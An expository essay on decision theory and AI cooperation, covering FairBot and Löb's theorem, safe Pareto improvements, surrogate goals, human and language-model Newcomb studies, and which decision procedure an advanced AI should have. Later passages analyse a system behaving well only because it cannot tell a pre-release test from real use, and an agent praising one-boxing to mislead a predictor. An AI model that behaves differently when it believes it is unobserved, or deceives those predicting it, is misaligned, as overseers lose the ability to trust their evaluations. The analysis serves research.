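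If two programs each simulate the other to predict what it will do, each simulation starts another, and the process never ends. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent's move against it and copies that move. If that probability is 1%, two such programs run through about 100 layers of simulation on average before one layer cooperates outright. Every layer above copies it, so the two programs always cooperate with each other. However, the program also cooperates 1% of the time with an opponent that always defects. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

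### FairBot and Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces simulation with proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, in standard arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

FairBot also cooperates with a copy of itself. This is not obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate using Löb's theorem, under which a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. A reliable system can therefore prove that conditional only for statements it can prove anyway, which is surprising because one might expect it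 to be able to do so for every statement.

The theorem's own proof uses a sentence, L, which says "if L has a proof, then S is true". Logicians have a standard way to construct such self-referring sentences. The system then reasons as follows:

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove "L has a proof". Combining this with L gives a proof of S.
2. By assumption, if S has a proof, S is true. So if L has a proof, S is true.
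3. But that is exactly what L says, so the system has proved L.
4. L therefore has a proof, and from step 2 it follows that S is true.

Let S be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If S had a proof, FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. This conditional is provable in arithmetic from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem S is provable too. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

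The result depends on what the program tries to prove. If a program defects when it can prove that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates, the same argument shows that two copies of it will defect against each other. Löb's theorem is also why the agent in the five-and-ten problem took the smaller bill. In each case, finding the proof leads the agent to act in a way that makes the proof's conclusion true.

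Barasz and colleagues show that the two FairBots needn't be identical. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". A proof of A makes B true, and a proof of B makes A true, so a proof of both would make both true. Löb's theorem then applies to the combined statement. The programs can use different programming languages, and even somewhat different systems of logic. A real program can search only a limited number of proofs, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* develops a bounded version of the theorem that allows such programs to cooperate if they search far enough.

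*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. If a player switches to a program that defects against FairBot, FairBot defects too, and the player gets 2 points instead of 3.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn FairBot 4 points instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

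FairBot passes both tests, but PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger logic to prove that it passes the second. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it can't find a proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. Gödel showed that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so for the second test PrudentBot uses arithmetic plus the assumption that arithmetic is consistent.

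With the payoffs above, the program named on the left scores:

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| DefectBot | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| FairBot | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third party. Otherwise, once it had proved that FairBot would cooperate with it, it could not distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

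Exploiting a program because it is unconditionally kind may seem unattractive, but Barasz and colleagues defend it with the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and make her much sicker, which might lead to a hospital outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a partner that always cooperates, yet she owes the virus nothing. The example is fair for viruses, but it doesn't show that exploiting a kind person is acceptable, because that person's welfare may matter to the agent in its own right.

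PrudentBot is not the best program against every opponent. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it rewards CooperateBot and punishes PrudentBot. No program can do best against every opponent if opponents can reward or punish any feature of its code, much as no decision theory can do best against every unfair predictor.

Barasz and colleagues compare the exchange of code to Newcomb's problem and draw on alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory. But even a causal agent has a reason to submit FairBot, because the other program reads her code and her choice of program therefore affects what it does. The dispute over decision theory arises again only if she must choose her act after the other side has finished reading. The results also assume a perfectly reliable exchange of code and may require enormous computations. Barasz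 and colleagues claim to have shown that such cooperation is possible, but not that it is practical.

*Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes an agent that goes through proofs until it finds one that it should cooperate or one that it should defect, and acts on it. If it finds neither, it runs forever. The paper proposes this design because Barasz and colleagues' agents would cooperate if arithmetic were inconsistent, since they could then prove anything. The new agent's choice would instead depend on the order in which it searched.

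In this version, "I should cooperate" means that there is a proof that the opponent cooperates, and "I should defect" means that a proof that the opponent defects comes before a proof that the agent defects. The agent cooperates with itself and defects against DefectBot. Like FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot, so it fails to exploit an unconditional cooperator. The proposal is informal, and transhumanist_atom_understander found the two conditions by brute force and admits having no rationale for them. The program that checked the results ran out of time on self-cooperation, and the argument for that case relies on an intermediate result found by Claude, Anthropic's language model.

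### Making conflict harmless

Proof-based agents can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because both sides know which outcome they are trying to reach. When several agreements are possible and each side prefers a different one, the same methods don't determine which one to choose. The agents may then do better by making disagreement less harmful than by trying to rule it out.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the land or give way. Each commission can back its choice with an army, and an armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both normally arm. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

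The countries can agree in advance to send only unarmed leaders, and to reward their commissions as though a clash between two leaders were as bad as a war. In this table, Aliceland's payoff comes first:

| What the commissions choose | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions are told to use | What the countries get under the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
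| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both give way | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same figures as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that when they fail to agree, each country gets 1 instead of −3. For example, if each commission demanded the land a quarter of the time, the countries would go to war one time in sixteen. The agreement would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But neither country needs to know these probabilities to see that the agreement is safe, because neither does worse in any row. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, after the economists' term for a change that makes nobody worse off.

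The scheme assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they treat two games with the same structure in the same way. If they demanded more often because they knew nobody would die, Aliceland might get 1 in a case where it would otherwise have got 2. Each country's promise must also be conditional on the other's, because if one country secretly sent an army against an unarmed opponent, it would gain 5 and the other would lose 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a program equilibrium can enforce such an arrangement if the original game would have given each side at least what it could guarantee itself. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that can be checked afterwards from how the game was played, such as a promise not to use certain options.

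### Surrogate goals

An agent can use the same idea against threats by adopting a surrogate goal. In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her preferences so that she also desperately wants to keep a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across from existing. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out that threat, nobody dies.

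Adopting a surrogate goal differs from refusing to give in. Bob still gains as much from threatening Alice as he did before, so he has no reason to punish her for the change. But for the same reason, a surrogate goal doesn't stop him from extorting money, and only reduces the harm when a threat fails.

It can fail in several ways. Bob must believe that Alice really cares about the sphere, and once she does care, she has a reason to hide that from him. If he thinks she is bluffing, he will threaten her life as before. He may also threaten both her life and the sphere to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests letting the surrogate harm grow without limit, so that Bob can raise the stakes by making a bigger sphere.

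The surrogate threat must also be about as attractive to Bob as the original. If platinum is scarce, he may go back to threatening Alice's life. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, points out that Bob may know things that Alice doesn't about the drawbacks of each threat for him, such as how other people would react. To be safe, she could make the surrogate threat more tempting than the original, but that would encourage more threats.

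A surrogate goal should not affect the agent's behaviour when nobody is threatening it. An AI that cared about burned money as much as about real harm might waste effort preventing banknotes from burning. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tested ways of giving language models a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios. In one example, someone who might have spent $100 on advertisements attacking the agent's owner threatens to burn the $100 instead. The best method first detects a surrogate threat, then translates it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and then decides how to respond to that. Keeping these steps separate matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in. Extra training was about as good as the three-step method at making models respond to both kinds of threat in the same way, and both did much better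 than simple instructions, but the three-step method had fewer side effects. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model, and the threats were hypothetical, so the results provide little evidence about whether a real opponent would find the arrangement credible.

Even a credible scheme can change what agents demand. If conflict becomes less harmful, an agent may demand 60% instead of 50%. The other side can foresee this and refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore looks for conditions under which an agent's demands don't depend on whether the other side joins the scheme. It also suggests that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

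Finally, the two sides may prefer different safe improvements, which creates a new source of conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines how far such schemes can reduce coordination failures. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the result as showing that each agent can have its own reason to accept a scheme that leaves it no worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. But this requires agents to commit independently of each other, be able to verify how the other would have responded to different commitments, and expect no harsher treatment from agents that don't use the scheme. An agent that wins a commitment race by moving first violates the independence condition, though the Center's unpublished work suggests that the main argument may hold without it.

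## How people and language models choose when they are predicted

Philosophers remain divided over the original two-box problem. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, polled philosophers in late 2020. Its *Survey Results* show that of the 1,071 who answered the question, 39.0% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and 30.8% gave some other answer, such as being undecided. (The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could choose more than one answer.) Another 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer.

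Specialists lean much further towards two boxes. Among the 48 respondents who worked on decision theory, 73% preferred both boxes and 21% preferred one. Their view deserves weight because they know the arguments best. But the LessWrong community, which has also argued about the problem for years, leans the other way. In a 2013 survey of the community, cited in the June 2025 blog post *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, 63% favoured one box and 7% favoured two. People in both groups probably learned the problem from writers who already had a preferred answer, so neither majority is independent evidence that its answer is right.

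In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, their account of the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers say that philosophers often cite how widely a view is held to argue that it deserves to be taken seriously. They don't claim that the results are a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on the truth. Polls and experiments are better suited to finding out what people do when they think someone has predicted their choice.

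### People who have not studied decision theory

Most people in the early studies preferred one box. After Gardner discussed the problem in Scientific American, 652 readers sent in their choices in 1974, and 74% would have taken one box. The same was true of 17 of the 19 participants in a 1979 experiment by MacCrimmon and Larson, and 26 of the 40 in a 1992 experiment by Shafir and Tversky.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects these results and explains why they are hard to interpret. The magazine's readers had just seen an argument for each side, and only those who cared enough wrote in. Some of MacCrimmon and Larson's participants may have thought that their choice could change the prediction after it was made. Anyone who believes that has an ordinary causal reason to take one box, so we can't tell from her answer whether she prefers evidential decision theory (EDT)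 to causal decision theory (CDT).

Shafir and Tversky tried to rule this out by making the predictor a computer program that worked from a database. Most people still took one box, which Shafir and Tversky attributed to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though they could influence the past without believing that they can. This explanation assumes that nobody has a good reason to take one box unless the choice can affect the past, which evidential and functional decision theorists deny.

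The paper then reports two new studies. Most people took one box in the first, but most took both in the second, which did more to rule out backwards causation. The paper suggests that more people will take both boxes when the story rules out backwards causation more firmly. If so, the early polls overstated popular support for one-boxing, though the evidence comes from comparing separate studies.

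The paper also checks whether ordinary two-boxers think like causal theorists. A causal theorist who woke up after the choice with no memory of it would hope to learn that she had taken one box, although she regards two-boxing as the better choice. The two-boxers in these studies didn't distinguish good news from a good choice in this way, so they apparently reach the causal theorist's answer without the distinction that Joyce considers crucial to defending it.

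### An AI predictor that made no predictions

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people a similar choice for real money in four preregistered online studies with 1,305 participants. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants learned that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if it had predicted they would take Box B alone. They also learned that they could no longer change the box's contents. For the control groups, a random wheel or generator determined what Box B held.

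No AI actually predicted the participants' choices. In the first study, for instance, the program always put $3 in Box B for the AI group. Nobody told the participants how accurate the system was, so they had to judge this from their own ideas about AI.

| Study | What participants were told | Share who took one box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | A random wheel decides | 26.0% |
| 1 | An AI has predicted you | 41.0% |
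| 2 (601 people) | A random generator decides | 15.3% |
| 2 | An AI has predicted you | 45.0% |
| 2 | An AI has predicted you, after a chat with you | 42.0% |
| 3 (303 people, imaginary cases) | No prediction | 10.6% |
| 3 | An AI has predicted you | 26.7% |
| 3 | A human expert has predicted you | 36.6% |

Across the first two studies, the odds of one-boxing (the number of people who take one box divided by the number who take both) were 3.39 times as high with the supposed AI predictor as with a random device. The chat in Study 2 was designed to impress people but made no detectable difference. In it, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 asked about things like the person's last expensive purchase and attitude to luck, described their personality, and finally claimed to know what they would do next.

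In the random conditions, where a wheel decides, taking one box is neither a cause of the $3 nor evidence for it, so every theory recommends taking both. Yet between 15% and 26% of people took one. Some of the one-boxing in the AI conditions is therefore probably confusion or guesswork too, and only the increase over the random conditions, 15 points in Study 1 and nearly 30 in Study 2, needs a different explanation.

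Naito and Shirado calculate that one-boxing cost participants between 10.7% and 42.9% of what they would have earned if everyone had taken both boxes, depending on what the AI is assumed to have predicted. About 42.9% of participants in the AI groups took one box. If Box B was always empty, each of them got nothing instead of $1, so average earnings fell by 42.9%. If it was always full, each got $3 instead of $4, a quarter less, so average earnings fell by 10.7%. In both cases the prediction has no connection with the choice, so these losses don't show that one-boxing loses money against a predictor that is often right.

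### Did the participants follow evidential decision theory?

The small prize is a third of the large one, so EDT favours taking one box only if the predictor's accuracy is above Lewis's threshold of (1 + 1/3)/2, or 66.7%.

After choosing, but before seeing the result, participants in Study 2 estimated how often the AI would match their choice in 100 attempts. The average was 62.1% without the chat and 62.9% with it. At 62%, the expected payoffs are:

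- One box: 0.62 × $3 = $1.86
- Both boxes: $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14

EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes if the predictor is as accurate as the average participant estimated. Estimates varied, so some one-boxers may have put the accuracy above two thirds. But one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates, which would be surprising if people chose mainly by doing EDT's calculation.

To explain the similarity, Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxers also treat their final act as tied to the choice they expected to make. Two-boxers may think that the AI foresaw their inclination but that they are still free to depart from it. A model that mixed evidential and causal reasoning fitted the choices much better than a purely causal model, but only slightly better than a purely evidential one. Under the mixed model, there was an 82.6% probability that people relied more on evidential reasoning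 with the AI than with the random device. This is suggestive, but Naito and Shirado acknowledge that it is below the usual 95% standard.

One participant gave the textbook argument that if the AI is highly accurate, taking only Box B is the way to get the most money. Others expected the AI to predict that they would play safe and take the guaranteed dollar, so they took only Box B to prove it wrong. This is a mistake under any decision theory, because Box B would be empty if the AI had predicted two-boxing. People who one-box for this reason aren't following EDT, even though EDT also recommends one-boxing when the predictor is accurate.

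### Human experts and repeated forecasts

The imaginary cases in Study 3 were set in ordinary life. In one, a job applicant has finished her interviews with a company that makes offers only to candidates it predicts won't interview elsewhere. The company has already decided about her, and she must choose whether to accept an interview with another firm. Declining is equivalent to taking one box. People made this kind of choice more often when a human expert did the predicting than when an AI did, so the effect isn't limited to AI. However, some respondents disliked the idea of an employer using AI this way and said they wouldn't want to work there. An offer from that company was worth less to them, so we can learn little from their choices about how they reason about predictors.

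In Study 4, participants made the choice five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. It always predicted one-boxing for 100 of them and two-boxing for the other 101. Among those 101, the share taking one box fell to 30.6% by the last round, still twice the 15.3% in Study 2's random conditions. Naito and Shirado conclude that the effect persists even when the predictions repeatedly fail.

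That conclusion needs qualifying, because a forecast of two-boxing fails only when the person takes one box. Only people who had one-boxed in every round had seen it fail every time, which meant four failures before their fifth choice. Someone who had always taken both boxes had seen it succeed every time. Even so, anyone who kept finding Box B empty after taking it alone had good reason, under any of the theories, to take the guaranteed dollar next time.

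The share of one-boxers hardly changed in the group for which the AI always predicted one-boxing. A participant in this group who always one-boxed earned $3 each time and never saw the AI make a wrong prediction. She had no evidence that Box B would also have been full if she had taken both boxes.

The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, although its predictions never changed. It rose because people who were always predicted to two-box became more likely to do so. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy and warn that an observer could mistake it for an improvement in the AI.

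### A question set for language models

Late in 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues released a dataset of questions for testing how language models handle Newcomb-like problems. Its capability questions have correct answers, and ask, for example, what EDT or CDT would recommend in a given scenario. Its attitude questions ask what the model itself would do in cases where the theories disagree. A model can therefore score well on the capability questions whichever theory it favours.

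Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with better capability scores were more likely to one-box and to give other answers that agree with EDT. The same was true of models that did better on general measures of ability, such as an exam covering many subjects and a ranking based on users' votes. The models they tested are now old, but Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, cited in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), found the same association. In a later analysis, the correlation between capability and rejecting CDT's answers was 0.97 for Anthropic's models, 0.55 for OpenAI's models and about 0.8 for all developers together.

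General ability still helped to predict a model's attitude after the researchers had controlled for how well it understood the particular scenario. This is evidence against one explanation of the correlation, that all models have the same slight preference for EDT and more capable ones are just better at working out what it recommends. Another possible explanation is that developers trained newer models on more text from LessWrong, or on the output of other models that favour one-boxing. Nobody has established the cause. The correlation isn't a good argument for EDT in any case, since most human specialists, who also understand the problems well, favour two-boxing.

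The dataset also doesn't clearly show that the models favour EDT over functional decision theory (FDT), because the two theories give the same answer to most of its questions. When asked directly, models usually state a preference for FDT or updateless decision theory.

In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a discussion of Anthropic's report on that model, Cooper examined the attitude questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, and found that sixteen of them were poor evidence of which theory the model accepted. One question is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that a program will make an agent behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which is labelled the causal answer in the dataset. But a supporter of EDT could easily answer "no" too, because the question is also about what an assistant owes its user.

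### Familiar puzzles and unfamiliar numbers

Newcomb's problem is so famous that a model may have learned an answer to it in training. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* asked nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, whether they would one-box or two-box, with web search turned off. All nine chose to one-box, although Mistral's model at first declined to answer and had to be pressed.

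The post notes that models which repeated academic philosophers would be biased towards taking two boxes, but that LessWrong has plenty of writing in favour of taking one. It also mentions preliminary results in which models cooperated with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma less often than they took one box. Lewis argued that the two problems have the same structure, so a model that follows a general principle should treat them alike, though a model that has learned the standard answer to a famous puzzle might not.

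An informal test in early 2026 asked the same question of seven newer models and again found only one-boxers. It then changed the large prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001. The small prize is now almost as valuable as the large one, so the predictor must be right more than 99.95% of the time before EDT or FDT favours one box. With 99% accuracy, the expected payoffs are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
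- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

Only the models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, switched to two boxes. xAI's Grok 4 worked out roughly these figures and still recommended one box, although neither theory supports that at 99%. Claude Opus 4.5 answered that the logic was the same as before and one-boxing still won if the predictor was reliable. The question included no accuracy figure, so this could be correct for an almost perfect predictor. But the answer leaves out how much the new prize raises the accuracy threshold, which suggests it came from the well-known version of the problem.

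The same test included the smoking lesion. One model declined to give a personal answer, and the rest chose to smoke. FDT recommends this combination of taking one box and smoking, so the models may be following FDT, but they may also know the usual answer to this puzzle. Cooper mentions a dataset question analogous to a version of the smoking lesion. On that question, FDT and EDT with the tickle defence both recommend the equivalent of smoking, but Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of giving it up. The informal test used the earlier Opus 4.5, so this doesn't prove that one model reasoned inconsistently, but it is a reason not to infer a model's general theory from its answers to famous examples.

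The wording of the question can also affect the answer. In another informal test, Anthropic's Claude Fable took both boxes by default but only one when the prompt told it to disregard the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. Its default answer may have been partly a report of what experts believe. Even a sincere statement might not match what a model would do. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* points out that an agent can profit by praising one-boxing and then taking both boxes if the predictor is unreliable enough to believe what it is told.

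### Playing against a similar model

Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour more directly by having models play games for points. In their main experiment, nine models faced a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They also told it that the other agent had the same information and that its decision-making was X% similar to the model's own, meaning similar in how the two reason and reach conclusions about the same problem. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and each model answered ten times at every level.

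| Model | If the prompt doesn't mention similarity | As the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Cooperates more, and every time from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then falls back to never |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects | Always defects |
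| GPT-4o, an older model | Mixes the two acts | Cooperates slightly more |

The similarity at which a model should switch from defecting to cooperating depends on what "80% similar" means. Suppose it means that the other agent has an 80% chance of making the same choice as the model. Call that chance s. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting is worth s + 3(1 − s), so cooperating is better only if s is above 75%. Many of the models instead assumed that an agent who didn't match their choice would defect. In that case cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is 50%. Both calculations treat the model's own choice as evidence about the other agent's, as EDT does, and a causal agent would reject both.

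Several models' responses to changes in the game suggest that they were calculating. Multiplying every payoff by three or ten, which leaves the threshold unchanged, made little difference. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 by making each player's cooperation worth more to the other, the threshold fell from 50% to 20%, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating at correspondingly low similarity. Gemini also switched more sharply to cooperation, at about 50%, when it had a larger reasoning budget. These adjustments are better evidence of a general method than an answer to Newcomb's problem is, because a model can't just recall the right threshold for each new table of payoffs.

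Kundu and colleagues also used another model to classify the reasoning that players wrote before choosing. At every level of similarity, most explanations mentioned getting the most points for oneself, and few mentioned the total for both players. As similarity rose, more explanations argued that similar agents would reach the same decision, up to 96% of them. The cooperation therefore seems to have come from a belief that the choices were correlated rather than from kindness. GPT 5.4 mini used the similarity to argue for defection. At 100%, it argued that defection is dominant, that the other agent would see this too, and that both would therefore defect. Claude Haiku gave the same argument at 100%, although at 80% it had sometimes calculated that cooperation was worth 1.6 points and defection 1.4.

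Other models were sensitive to the wording. When the prompt described the agents as 20% different instead of 80% similar, Claude Haiku always defected, and Gemma cooperated only if the stated difference was zero. Adding a third player also reduced cooperation. Gemini still cooperated at high rates when similarity was at least 60%, but Claude stopped cooperating entirely, and DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time.

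### When the similarity score means nothing

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it helps predict how the other agent will choose. Kundu and colleagues therefore told the models where the score came from. It could be based on the two agents' answers to moral dilemmas, personality tests, difficult exam questions or the Newcomb-like question set, or on how often their random coin tosses or die rolls had matched.

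The source made very little difference. Only DeepSeek's and Gemma's answers reflected the fact that matching coin tosses and die rolls are no evidence of how another agent decides, and even these models cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini and Claude responded to the random scores much as they did to the others. Neither EDT nor FDT supports cooperating because of matching coin tosses. People can make similar mistakes, and Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to a stranger who shared their birthday.

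They then calculated real similarity scores in two ways and let five of the models play each other. One method measured how often two models gave the same answers to a set of questions. The other asked each model to read the other's answers and explanations and judge how similar it was. The table gives the average points per player. Both players get 1 if they always defect and 2 if they always cooperate.

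| Questions behind the score | Score from matching answers | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Difficult exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The last row shows that cooperation can depend heavily on who assesses the similarity. The models often gave different answers to the exam questions, so their measured similarity was low and they almost always defected. When they read each other's reasoning, they rated one another as highly similar and often cooperated. They did better using these ratings, but a model that merely sounds similar could exploit a partner that trusts them.

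The models played only for points in a single game, whereas participants in Naito and Shirado's money studies could win up to $4. The instructions also told the models what to pursue. The games therefore test how a model reasons towards a given goal. They do not show whether it would make the same choices with a user's money, over many interactions, or against an opponent that had studied it in advance.

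## Which decision procedure an advanced AI should have

The models in Kundu and colleagues' games had only a stated percentage as evidence of how alike they were. An AI system could also meet exact copies of itself, or people who have its code and can run it to see what it does. Neal set such cases aside because nobody can copy a human being, but copying software and running it to see what it does is ordinary.

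### Copies, tests and readable code

Oesterheld (2019) points out in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that successful programs normally exist in many copies. At the time, these copies interacted only in ways that programmers had fixed in advance. In 2026, Kundu and colleagues described AI agents meeting in consumer markets, automated bidding and social networks, often with both sides running on the same family of language model because most users want one of the few best models. Exact copies are rarer, because two agents would need the same model, surrounding software and instructions. But models from different companies also tend to make similar errors, partly because they learn from overlapping data.

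Developers can also predict the systems they build. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can tell with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. The payoffs, which match those in Kundu and colleagues' games, are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 3 for a lone defector. If the programmers do whatever they expect the AI to do, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from defecting.

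A test before release can have the same structure. Suppose developers put a system in a simulated workplace and release it only if it behaves well there. The test corresponds to the prediction, and release corresponds to the million dollars. If the system can't tell the test from real work, even causal decision theory (CDT) can recommend good behaviour. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) discusses the reason in the context of Newcomb's problem. An agent that is the predictor's simulation causes the box to be full by taking one box, while the real agent loses $1,000 by doing so. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be either and cares about what the real agent wins. One-boxing then gains it 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 on average, and a chance of about 0.1% of being the simulation would be enough to justify it. The argument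 fails once the agent can tell that it is not in a simulation.

People who ask which decision theory an advanced AI should follow may want to know which theory would best serve the AI's goals, which one the AI would adopt if it could rewrite itself, or which would be safest for people. These questions can have different answers. A theory that helps an AI resist blackmail serves its goals, but that is good for people only if they share those goals. Oesterheld notes that someone who had found the right theory for herself might still want to build a different one into a machine.

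### What a causal agent would change about itself

If an AI can edit its own code, its developers might hope to leave the whole problem to it. An intelligent system has a reason to improve the way it makes decisions, so perhaps it would end up with a good theory wherever it started. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it wouldn't. Their example is an AI that will play the same prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy:

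1. The AI may rewrite its decision rule.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy may rewrite its rule again.
4. The copies play.

At step 1, before it is copied, an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) rewrites itself to cooperate. Its copies will inherit whatever rule it adopts, so the change causes both to cooperate and get 2 each instead of 1. If it doesn't make the change then, it will reject the same change at step 3, even though its goals are the same, because the other copy is now a separate system that it can't influence. Both copies therefore defect and get 1 each.

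An agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT) and rewrites itself adopts "Son-of-CDT", which ignores predictions based on information gathered before the rewrite. Anyone with a copy of the agent's old code can therefore exploit it.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant of their market-crash blackmail problem, in which a researcher demands $100 million to stop a virus that would cost the AI $150 million. In the variant, the researcher has stolen the AI's original code, and the AI can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to use the virus. The AI would do best to be the kind of system that uses this chance to bind itself to refuse payment, because the researcher could predict this from the original code and would then not use the virus.

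A causal agent doesn't commit to refusing payment, because the researcher's forecast comes from the stolen code, which nothing the AI does now can change. If the forecast is that it will pay, the virus is coming anyway, and a commitment to refuse would turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain of that forecast would pay $49 million to avoid being bound to refuse. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) would make the commitment, because it treats its present choice and the researcher's forecast as results of the same function.

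The danger depends on what the thief can learn from old code. A system that has since learned a lot may be hard to predict from an early version. But developers keep earlier versions, and the example shows that even a causal agent that fully understands this weakness has no reason to fix it. Soares and Fallenstein say that evidential decision theory (EDT) is unstable for similar reasons.

Yudkowsky and Soares criticize CDT for failing to endorse its own use. Whether or not they are right, developers who chose CDT for its safety would have to ask how long a system that can change itself would keep using it.

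### What a system learns from rewards

Developers don't write a decision theory into most current AI systems. They often use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different acts, receives numerical rewards and comes to prefer the acts that brought the highest rewards. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what happens when the rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its acts in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021).

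Their example is a self-driving car. Suppose its makers test it by choosing a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving does better because it prevents accidents. Once many careful cars are on the road, other drivers learn that these cars are timid and start to cut in front of them. Journeys take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The daily test couldn't have revealed this, because it compared acts while other people's expectations stayed the same.

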